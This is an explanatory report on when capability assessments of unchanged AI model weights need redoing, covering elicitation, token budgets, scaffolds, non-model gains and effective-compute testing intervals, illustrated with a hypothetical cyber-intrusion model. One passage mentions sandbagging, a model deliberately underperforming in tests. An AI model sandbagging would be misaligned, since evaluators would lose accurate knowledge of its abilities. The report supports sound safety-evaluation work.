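# When a capability assessment of unchanged AI model weights must be redone

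## What does a capability claim about fixed weights say?

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model further. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and a released model is one of these checkpoints. Unless the company updates it, users in June use the same weights as users in January.

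Before a release, developers and government institutes test whether a model could help with serious harm, such as an attack on a computer network or the making of a pathogen. They use the results to make capability claims, which are statements about what a model can or cannot do under stated conditions of use. The inability claim matters most for a release decision. It states that the model cannot do something dangerous even when skilled people try to make it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that developers largely relied on such arguments, often without spelling them out. Some of these claims no longer hold for newer models, but developers still make inability claims about higher levels of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rates the model "High" in cybersecurity, below "Critical". A model would count as Critical if, for instance,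 it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems with no human help. To support the claim that GPT-5.5 is below Critical, OpenAI tested it on widely deployed software, where it produced no working exploit of critical severity against standard configurations.

The difficulty is that the weights behind a claim like this can stay the same while people learn to get more out of them.

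### One set of weights, many scores

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Some methods take little compute. A prompt can include worked examples or ask for step-by-step reasoning, and tools let the model search the web or run code. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps; when used in a test, it is also called a harness. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on specialised examples, takes more compute, though *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that it typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Although fine-tuning alters a copy of the weights, a claim that a model can't do something must still cover it, because anyone who holds the original weights can make such a copy.

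Tests also differ widely in inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering or acting. Testers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a typical published limit is 64,000 tokens per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), allowed 5 million tokens and let the models submit one answer after another.

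GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run in a setting that uses extra compute in parallel. In OpenAI's tests, the extra compute raised the score on a biochemistry test from 32.32% to 39.26%. It didn't help on a harder test, picking out the one protein in five that binds to its target, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and Pro scored 0.0%. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could change the risk.

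### The least a model can do, and the most

A model that completes a task in a sound test can do that task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better prompts, better tools or a larger budget. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues, who deliberately kept their methods simple, describe their own results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit.

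An inability claim concerns the most a model can do, which no score can establish without a supporting argument. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper limit on what a model might achieve in use. A red team plays the part of real attackers, and the limit holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. This is plausible for some attackers, since a hundred full-time contractors are probably more capable than the lone terrorists they represent. But no red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, whose later methods could make an openly released model far more dangerous. Redwood Research therefore restricts the argument to periods in which neither the model nor its surroundings change.

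The 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues sets out the steps for assessing a claim about a model's cyber capabilities. The assessor starts with a risk model that specifies an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The assessor can't test this scenario directly, so they use proxy tasks, such as exercises in which the solver must find a hidden string inside a target system. They then set a threshold, the score at which the non-expert would be working at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Finally, they run the model on the tasks and compare its score with the threshold.

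Each substitution adds an assumption, which the template states as a side-claim. The test tasks must resemble the real ones, the threshold must separate one tier of attacker from the next, the test must be free of material errors, and the elicitation must have gone as far as the risk model requires. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion loses its support even though no recorded score changes.

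The standard inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) requires that the systems remain incapable of the proxy tasks "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window". A test run at the start of that window can make this likely, but it cannot show what happens later. The sample wording in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The same example then cites training that makes the model refuse forbidden requests, which confuses refusal with inability, since a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Goemans and colleagues separate the two by defining inability as what holds "even absent any safeguards".

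### Model M

In a hypothetical case, a developer completes a full assessment of Model M, the complete evaluation that supports a formal decision, on 1 January. The developer claims that M succeeds in under 5% of attempts at a defined cyber task, a 32-step intrusion into a simulated corporate network, when each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens. The step count and token budget follow The Last Ones, a simulated network that AISI uses for such tests.

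The words "of attempts" matter because repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 5% per attempt would pass a scenario about 56% of the time, assuming independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The 56% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can retry undetected.

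The developer also states a margin, which is the distance between M's measured performance and the level at which the claim would fail. The margin is expressed in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms so that models trained in different ways can be compared. M's margin is 4x, meaning the developer estimates that a model trained with four times M's effective compute would only just reach the 5% line.

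To compare a new scaffold with that margin, we need to express the scaffold's effect in the same unit. Davidson and colleagues do this with the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, first without the new method and then with it, and estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach the higher performance without the method. The gain is C′/C. M's claim still holds, barely, for a scaffold with a gain of 3, but not for one with a gain of 5.

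This calculation is rough, partly because the size of a gain depends on the task. A calculator helps a great deal with arithmetic but may not help at all with a network intrusion. Davidson and colleagues also don't know how the gains from several methods combine. Two methods with a gain of 2.5 each would exceed M's margin if the gains multiply (6.25), but might stay within it if they overlap. A margin is still better than none, and METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates the autonomous abilities of AI models, recommends one to allow for improvements that the developer might make before the next round of tests, and for those that malicious or reckless outsiders might make, particularly if someone steals the weights.

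### Three ways the claim can fail

The January assessment may have missed an ability that people could already elicit from M. Suppose the assessors used a clumsy scaffold, and in February an outside team with ordinary, published tools succeeds in 12% of attempts. The claim was already false when the developer made it. Goemans and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have deliberately underperformed ("sandbagging"), which they treated in 2024 as hypothetical. Insufficient effort is common enough that METR's evaluation guide has separate advice on "elicitation gaps".

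A capability claim can also be correct when made and later become outdated, because new methods, better tools or cheaper compute let users do more with the same weights. The standard example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could raise its performance significantly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) calls this capability overhang, meaning that a model has abilities of which the research community is unaware. GPT-3 arguably had this ability all along, so the case could also be classed as a missed ability. A more useful test is whether a competent team could have found the method at the time. The assessment was poor if they could have; otherwise it was sound and has since gone out of date.

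When compute gets cheaper, a claim with a stated token budget remains true but covers less of what attackers actually do. If the price of tokens falls to a tenth, an attacker with the same money can give M a billion tokens per attempt instead of the 100 million in the claim. Whoever maintains the claim therefore has to check whether its conditions still match what attackers do, as well as whether its number is still correct.

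The remaining possibility is a faulty test. Suppose one server in M's simulated network never started, so nobody could have completed step 19. We then can't tell from a score of zero whether M could have finished. The claim may still be true, but the test doesn't support it. OpenAI found a mild case in its own results when it investigated why GPT-5.5 had scored worse than its predecessor on avoiding hateful content. The drop came from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies permit. OpenAI had a reason to investigate because the fault made the model look bad, but testers don't have that reason when a fault makes a dangerous ability look absent.

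There is no sharp line between missed abilities and faulty tests. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a plateau in a model's results may come from a cap on the number of turns or a timeout, when more compute would still have helped. The elicitation was insufficient if the assessor chose the cap and reported it, but the test was faulty if nobody knew the cap was there.

### Gains that do not come from the base model

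A capability claim about fixed weights can become outdated even though the weights stay the same. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not depend on a better base model, and sorts their sources into three groups.

Inference gain comes from using more computation when a model is run. One example is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with about 4 billion weights. With recursive self-aggregation, it performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini in its "high" setting. Anyone can download such a model, so no company can cut off its users from this kind of gain.

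Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, including scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts and teams of cooperating copies. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. According to the paper, it was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Systems gain also includes fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, which alters the weights. Once a method is public, it spreads at almost no cost.

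Asset gain requires something that the original developer and testers do not have. In the paper's hypothetical example, a government runs a model inside a sophisticated cyber range that only the government can use, or combines the model with classified data. Asset gain is the hardest of the three to allow for in advance, because M's developer cannot measure the effect of an asset it has never seen. Few actors hold such assets, which limits the problem.

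Real cases often mix the categories. A cyber agent may be good at spotting flaws because of its scaffold and able to try many targets because of its compute. Goemans and colleagues consider the serious objection that the base model still limits what scaffolding or extra compute can achieve, and that the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that raising the minimum level of capability enables more people to do dangerous things, even if the maximum doesn't change. The objection matters less for a claim like M's than it might seem, because the claim concerns one particular level on one task, and a gain too small to move the frontier could still carry M past 5%.

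### Schedules and events

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires someone to retest a claim. Some triggers follow a schedule, such as after a set growth in training compute or a set length of time. Others respond to events, such as a new elicitation method, a fault found in a test, a striking result from a comparable model, or an incident. Shevlane and colleagues use both. They suggest evaluations at regular intervals during training and, after release, in response to events such as users finding new ways to prompt the model or the developer giving it new tools. Goemans and colleagues also suggest reassessing deployed models when new techniques emerge.

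If M's developer tests every six months, a scaffold published on 10 January goes unexamined until July. An event trigger could catch it within days if somebody reads the publication and sees that it bears on M's task, but it cannot catch a method that attackers keep secret. Event triggers can also fire often, which is affordable only if most of them lead to a light test (a cheap, mostly automated check) and the full assessment is reserved for cases where that check finds something.

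A new test is most useful while the developer can still act on the result. Redwood Research proposes periodic re-runs on the condition that the software stays secure on the developer's servers, so that the developer can notice a problem and respond. If the weights are open or stolen, the developer may learn that its claim has failed but be unable to withdraw the model.

A reassessment trigger that counts only further training never fires for weights that nobody trains further. For an unchanged Model M, only the passage of time or an event can trigger a reassessment.

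## How much more can the same weights do later?

Whether Model M is worth retesting depends on how much more people could get out of it than its assessors did in January. The cleanest evidence would come from testing one model at release and again two years later, each time with the best methods of the day. Most researchers have instead done something easier, comparing two methods or two budgets on one model at about the same date. Their results show how large the gains can be, but not how fast they arrive, and so not how long an assessment stays valid.

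### What new methods were worth up to 2023

Davidson and colleagues surveyed the methods known in 2023 and converted their effects into compute-equivalent gains. They searched published papers, rather than running experiments, for cases in which a small model with a new method beat a larger model without it. If the larger model took 20 times as much compute to train, the method's gain is at least 20-fold, so many of their figures are lower bounds.

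Davidson and colleagues' estimate for a method called verification shows how the calculation works. GPT-3 first attempts 7,500 mathematical word problems 100 times each. A copy of the model is then fine-tuned to predict whether a given solution is correct. In the test, the original model writes 100 solutions to each new problem, the copy rates them, and the highest-rated one counts as the answer. With verification, a version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion weights beat the version with 175 billion weights, which had only had ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. Both versions had seen the same 300 billion tokens in training, so their training compute differed roughly in proportion to their size. Davidson and colleagues put that difference at 26x, so verification improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did.

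The one-time fine-tuning took little compute. A solution is about 200 tokens long, so the fine-tuning covered 7,500 × 100 × 200 = 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the original training. But for each new problem, writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much inference compute as writing one. An attacker who needs only one success may accept that. A 26x gain on M's cyber task would be more than six times its 4x margin.

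Most of the methods in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | about 2 to over 26 | none | 5x to 50x |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10x |
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | 1 (no gain) to over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
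| LATS (an agent that explores a tree of possible actions) | over 10 on a coding test | none | 80x |
| Verification | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200x |

These numbers are probably too high for a typical task. Researchers who publish a new method tend to pick tests on which it does well. Some of the large models in the comparisons were also undertrained for their size, which makes them easier for a small model to beat. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation for step-by-step reasoning with more recent models, they found smaller gains. The gain from a single method also varies widely by task. Toolformer did better than a model with 20 times its training compute on factual and mathematical questions, but it improved little at translation even though one of its tools was a translator.

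A more basic problem for M is that a bare language model can't run code or browse a network, however much compute went into its training, so there is no baseline for an agent. The figure for LATS could be calculated only because bare models can also attempt short coding problems. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents with each other instead, but found little data for this. M's developer would have to compare a new scaffold with the old one on the intrusion task itself, then estimate how much extra training would have had the same effect.

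One case in the survey does show a method improving with time. Verification dates from 2021 and originally checked only the final answer. In 2023, other researchers had people check every step of a solution and trained the rating model on those judgements, which raised the score on a maths test by about 8 percentage points. In the same paper, a model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to another factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8, in training compute. The improvement needed almost no extra compute, though the labelling took thousands of hours of human work.

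A competent assessor in 2026 already uses worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and tools, so M's January result should include most of the gains Davidson and colleagues measured. How much further gain remains is an open question.

### Larger token budgets

The best recent evidence concerns inference compute. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The five benchmarks covered mathematics, expert knowledge, medicine and two kinds of software work. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. It was told whether each answer was right in five of the attempts but not in the other five. When the record of its work grew too long, the model wrote a summary and continued from that.

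The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the largest commonly used in published tests to the largest in the study.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Increase | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78x | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10x | 11.7 |
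| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4x | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9x | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625x | 0.3 |

The two large gains are averages of results that varied by more than 10 points either way. The study also used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means one or two more problems solved.

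The small gains have different explanations. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference, so the models could do little better under this set-up. The software benchmarks show little gain partly because their usual budgets are already large. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which started from a smaller budget, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. A developer who reports that extra compute "adds little" has to state the starting budget for readers to interpret the claim. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for earlier test set-ups, 42 gave no token limit.

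For a claim like M's, the results on cyber tasks matter most. McFadyen and colleagues took these from earlier AISI tests of a partly different set of models. On 71 short exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens, all ten models were still improving when the tokens ran out. AISI reports that about 8% of its short cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The Last Ones, the 32-step network on which M's task is modelled, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If M's assessors had stopped at 10 million, they would have recorded no complete intrusion, even if they had been testing the strongest model AISI had. AISI had already concluded from earlier work with the security company Irregular, published as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that evaluators need large token budgets to see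 what recent models can do in this field.

AISI's explanation is that long tasks need more tokens. Across its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens used in any successful run rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need for the task, although individual tasks vary a lot. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and dangerous-capability claims are often about those tasks.

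The gain from repeated submissions also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. The larger figure overstates the gain for someone asking an expert question, who usually can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. The results with feedback are realistic for M's task, because an exploit either opens the system or fails, so an attacker can usually tell whether it worked.

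Scores also depend on how people divide the tokens between attempts, so a claim that states only the total budget is incomplete. With the full budget in one long attempt, the models solved 41.7% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions on average. With the same budget split over ten separate attempts, at least one attempt succeeded on 60.6%. On FrontierMath the same change raised the figure only from 62.5% to 65.3%, presumably because a tenth of the budget is often too little to finish a hard proof or computation.

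None of these studies found a budget beyond which agents in general stop improving, but each further gain takes more tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and all four kept improving throughout. The paper measured improvement in Elo points, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Restarting many times and keeping the best result gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best result from ten times as many attempts has 10-to-1 odds of beating the best from the smaller set. Several systems beat that rate at small budgets by building on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, every system improved more slowly than that on average, so an attacker with 100 million tokens may do better by starting several new attempts than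 by prolonging one.

### Older models, newer models and the trend between them

The gain from a larger token budget depends heavily on the model. On the 71 cyber exercises, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved more with each tenfold increase in tokens. The rank correlation between release date and rate of improvement was 0.94, where 1 would mean every newer model improved faster than every older one. The correlation was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, which had only six models each, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The newer models mostly solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, while their savings in tokens were less regular.

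By contrast, newer models gained less than older ones from having their budget split into ten attempts, and on FrontierMath the three newest did slightly worse that way. Newer models already succeed more often on the first try, and they do better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

The gain from a larger budget also differs between companies' models. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark in which agents judge scientific ideas from a fixed collection of evidence, allowed 15, 30 or 50 messages per task. Claude models improved most as the limit rose, Gemini models started well and improved moderately, and GPT models levelled off earlier. A developer therefore can't assume that M will gain as much as another company's model, or as its own model from two years ago. In early 2024 the GPT-4 agents that METR tested had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. An assessor who set M's budget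 by that result would have allowed 1/200 of the tokens in M's claim.

AISI has expressed the effect in time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's short cyber tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For frontier models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is shaky because it is extrapolated beyond the longest task in the suite, which AISI states elsewhere takes 12 hours.

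Time horizons are better known as a way to track progress across successive models. METR and AISI plot each model's horizon and estimate how long the frontier horizon takes to double. AISI put the doubling time for cyber tasks at 4.7 months since late 2024, with every model limited to 2.5 million tokens. Each point on such a plot is a model with different weights. Leaving aside re-measurements after a change of test suite, the trend measures how quickly developers produce better models. It would look the same if no old model ever improved, so it can't be used to estimate how much M has gained since January.

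Giving this one model 20 times as many tokens lengthened its measured horizon about as much as a year of new releases had done at the old budget. The horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours, a factor of 6, which is about 2.6 doublings at 4.7 months each. The comparison is rough, and the latest models in AISI's tests were ahead of the 4.7-month trend, which would make the equivalent period shorter.

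For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend line is also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A model released in early 2025 therefore probably has less to gain from a larger token budget than one released in 2026, so the larger budget is less likely to overturn an older inability claim than a recent one.

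### One model on two harnesses

Elicitation depends on the harness as well as the number of tokens, and a gap between results from two harnesses is easy to mistake for growth over time. In a hypothetical example, two teams test M on the same day with the same token budget. One team uses a standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and M succeeds in 3% of attempts, so the claim about M holds. The other team uses a harness built for M, which keeps the useful parts of a long record in front of the model, and M succeeds in 9% of attempts, so the claim fails.

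M did not change between the two scores, and nobody discovered a new method in the meantime, so the 6-point difference does not measure how much a model gains over time. If the second team had built its harness a year later, the difference would have looked like a year's growth. To measure gains over time, testers would have to run the same model with the best harness available at each date.

A claim that a model cannot do something should be tested with the best harness available rather than a neutral one. Comparing companies fairly requires giving every model the same software, but an attacker will use whatever works best with the model at hand. The developer knows its model best, though, so a harness it builds may overstate what an outsider could achieve.

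### How large is the unused reserve?

In 2024 METR measured how much a model with fixed weights could gain from better software around it. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, system repairs and questions that required web searches. In a simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which had been through OpenAI's post-training (further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools), succeeded on 30%. METR then kept that version's weights fixed, rewrote the prompts and added better tools. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best. The success rate was then 38%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

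Only METR's 8-point gain was on a fixed model, since OpenAI's 25-point improvement involved new weights. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work. Two popular open-source agents did worse than METR's simplest scaffold, so extra software can also lower performance.

This fits the objection that the base model limits what anyone can build on it, which Goemans and colleagues took seriously. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) gives a recent example, in which agents had to improve other models through post-training. On a test of school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. On harder mathematics, the results plateaued. When a task needed a strategy that the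 agent hadn't started with, more tokens helped it refine its existing plan but not find a better one. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, likewise levelled off at a low score despite more tokens.

Late gains are also likely to be few because people move on to newer models. The models in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment replaced one another every three to six months. When a better model is available at a similar price, hardly anyone spends months improving prompts and scaffolds for the old one, and most attackers will switch too. Developers write new scaffolds for new models, so an old model benefits only to the extent that those scaffolds happen to suit it.

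But if people abandon each model after a few months, nobody finds out what it could have done with years of work, so the lack of reported gains is weak evidence that none were possible. GPT-3's gains from step-by-step prompting went unnoticed for many months. Few outside teams try to fine-tune a frontier model for a single purpose, because they can't get the weights. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, tried only some of the known techniques, and expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

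Interconnects' newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes post-training as drawing out what is already in a base model. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. On this view, a developer can keep drawing more capability from the same base model for a year or longer. Outsiders can do the same only if they have the weights, so the argument applies most to models whose weights are open or stolen. If M's weights never leave the developer's servers, the developer controls who can fine-tune M, and each new version it trains will need its own assessment.

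Much of the disagreement arises because developers have trained models more heavily on some tasks than on others. Coding is commercially valuable and easy to check automatically, so developers have put great effort into it, and an outsider with a clever scaffold will probably gain little more. But a developer has no reason to train a model on dangerous tasks such as breaking into power stations, and good reason not to. METR said of its own result that the abilities that matter for serious threats may be further from what OpenAI had optimised, which would leave more easy improvements to find. If so, METR's 8 points, measured mostly on question answering and reasoning, with some programming and system repairs, is too low a figure to rely on for an inability claim.

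A direct test would give a skilled team a strong model from 18 months ago, the best current methods and a large budget, then measure how close the model comes to today's models. Even if it fell well short, that would not be enough to support the developer's claim about M, which fails at a 5% success rate, far below the level of a current frontier model.

Until someone runs that test, the evidence will remain uneven. Gains from larger budgets are well documented on long tasks where the model can check its own work, and they can equal the gains from a year of new releases. The evidence for better scaffolds is weaker, since the 8-point gain in METR's experiment may have been due to chance. Hardly anyone outside the developers has measured how much determined fine-tuning for a dangerous task would add. A retest is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when the original assessment used a small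 budget, and when an attacker can check the results of the task and the developer never trained the model for it. A retest is least likely to be worthwhile when the assessors already raised the budget several hundredfold and the score stayed flat, as on HealthBench.

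## How far does one training checkpoint's result carry?

So far, this report has treated Model M's weights as fixed. During training, the weights change between checkpoints, so a test of an earlier checkpoint is strictly a test of a different model. But no developer has the resources to fully assess every checkpoint it saves. Developers test some checkpoints and apply the results to later ones, sometimes including the model they release. The question is how much further training can happen before the claim needs a new test.

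A finding that a checkpoint can do something dangerous usually applies to later checkpoints too, because further training seldom removes an ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) relied on this. If a model turned out to need stronger protection against theft than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training any other model that had become at least as capable. A finding of inability readily applies only to weaker checkpoints. It applies to stronger ones up to a limit, which the large developers measured in effective compute in their early safety policies.

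### How developers estimate effective compute

To estimate effective compute, a developer first trains a series of increasingly large models with the same recipe and measures each model's cross-entropy loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as training compute grows. The developer then measures the loss of a new model, which may have been trained with better data or a better algorithm, and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss.

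Suppose training the new model took 3 times as much compute as the old one, but matching it with the old recipe would have taken 12 times the old model's compute. The new model's effective compute is then 12 times the old model's, and better algorithms account for a factor of 4. The compute-equivalent gain of a scaffold is worked out the same way.

Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its policy, defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have taken to train without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning, and gave test-set loss as an example of a way to track it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, used fitted curves of this kind to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute in one figure. Google added that a 6x increase in this figure corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Training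 compute grows with model size times the amount of data, so if a developer enlarges both equally, 6x compute means a model √6, or about 2.4, times as large, which fits Google's estimate.

By 2025 Anthropic had moved from measuring model improvement by loss towards measuring it by performance on relevant tasks. An increase of K now meant that a pretrained model had improved as much as if the company had multiplied the old model's training compute by K. Anthropic planned to track this on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and kept the option of replacing it. A "4x" at one company and a "6x" at another therefore don't necessarily measure the same kind of growth.

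### Steps of 2x, 4x and 6x

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during a training run. That December, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after every increase of more than 2x in effective compute and every major algorithmic breakthrough. Google was "aiming" to test after every 6x increase. Anthropic and Google each also set a time interval between tests to account for progress in fine-tuning.

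If effective compute grows by a factor G and the developer tests each time it grows by a factor k, the run contains ln(G)/ln(k) steps. The table shows the number of steps for a 100-fold increase over the last assessed model. It also shows the day of each test in a 100-day run, assuming that effective compute accumulates evenly, so that the new model matches the old one's effective compute on day 1.

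| Step | Early policy | Steps in a 100-fold increase | Test days | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | OpenAI, 2023 | 6.6 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 36 days |
| 4x | Anthropic, 2023 | 3.3 | 4, 16, 64 | 48 days |
| 6x | Google, 2024 | 2.6 | 6, 36 | 64 days |

The fraction left over is the stretch between the last scheduled test and the end of the run, which a test before release would cover. Because the steps multiply, the tests get further apart as the run goes on. With a 6x step, nobody has to test the model in the last 64 days, when it is most capable.

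A larger step between tests saves work. Anthropic expected serious tests to take a lot of time because they would probably require fine-tuning the checkpoint first. Its 2025 policy allowed about a month for the tests and the decision after a model reached the 4x mark. At that rate, six tests would take about six months of work for a training run of just over three months, while two tests would take about two months.

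The fine-tuning is necessary because a mid-run checkpoint has not been through post-training, which accounted for most of GPT-4's improvement in METR's experiment. A negative result from a raw checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the finished model. Anthropic also warned that performance may not rise in proportion to compute mid-run. It therefore committed to some fine-tuning for mid-run tests and considered full fine-tuning at higher levels of danger.

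The choice of baseline model also matters. Suppose a company releases three models, each with 3x the effective compute of the one before. If it compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, it never reaches a 4x trigger, although effective compute has grown 27-fold. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this by measuring from the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so the second release, at 9x, would have needed a new assessment. An increase below 4x did not by itself require further testing. If a model was just short of a danger threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could require testing after a smaller increase.

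### The space between the alarm and the danger

Testing after every 4x increase in effective compute is safe only if the model reaches the warning threshold well before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic aimed to set this threshold 6x in effective compute below the level it was worried about, and called the gap a buffer. In the worst case, a checkpoint falls just short of the threshold and training continues. By the next test, the model has 4x the effective compute and is 6/4 = 1.5x short of the dangerous level.

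Anthropic wanted that remaining 1.5x so that training could continue during the tests. It gives evaluators more time later in the run. In the 100-day run, a model that reaches a test on day 64 would reach the danger level on day 96, leaving about a month. A test on day 16 leaves eight days, and one on day 4 leaves two. A developer who wants a month for each test would have to pause training for the early ones.

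Google designed its alarm to go off before a model came within 6x of a critical level. It also spaced its tests 6x apart, so a model that just missed setting off the alarm could reach the critical level by the next test. Any improvement in scaffolds or prompts between tests would add to the model's capability, although Google allowed for three months of fine-tuning progress when it set the alarm.

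The same problem affects Model M, whose margin is 4x. If its developer continues training until effective compute has doubled, the January result still covers the new checkpoint. If someone also publishes a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 3, the combined growth could reach 6x, and the claim may fail even though neither change alone exceeded the margin. A developer that tracks training and elicitation separately has to count both against the same margin.

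### A smooth curve can hide a sudden rise

All of this assumes that dangerous abilities grow gradually with effective compute. The smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in the success rate on a long task. M's intrusion task has 32 steps, and M must get all of them right. If M has an 18% chance of failing each step, independently of the others, it completes the task in about 0.2% of attempts (0.82³²).

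Suppose also that the failure rate per step halves steadily with every 4x increase in effective compute. M then completes the task in about 1.3% of attempts at 2x, 5% at 4x, 9% at 6x and 23% at 16x. The 4x figure matches M's margin. A developer testing at every 2x increase would see M at 1.3% before it crossed the threshold, if the test were precise enough, but one testing at every 6x increase would find it already at 9%.

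The test would probably not be precise enough. With 50 attempts, the January model would most likely score zero, and so would the 2x model in about half of tests. Zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, so the developer can't tell from that result whether M is far below the 5% line or close to it. The developer can learn more from the number of completed steps. If an attempt ends at the first failure, M gets through about 4.5 steps on average in January, 7 at 2x and 10 at 4x, so the trend is visible long before complete intrusions become common.

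Partial scores give no warning when the obstacle is a single skill. If M can't do step 19 at all, its average progress may level off just short of that step, however well it does the others. Once training supplies the missing skill, M may become able to get through the rest of the network within one increment. Testing at smaller increments shortens the time such a change can go unnoticed, but can't predict it. Anthropic anticipated in 2023 that higher levels of danger might require a test every 2x, or a larger buffer.

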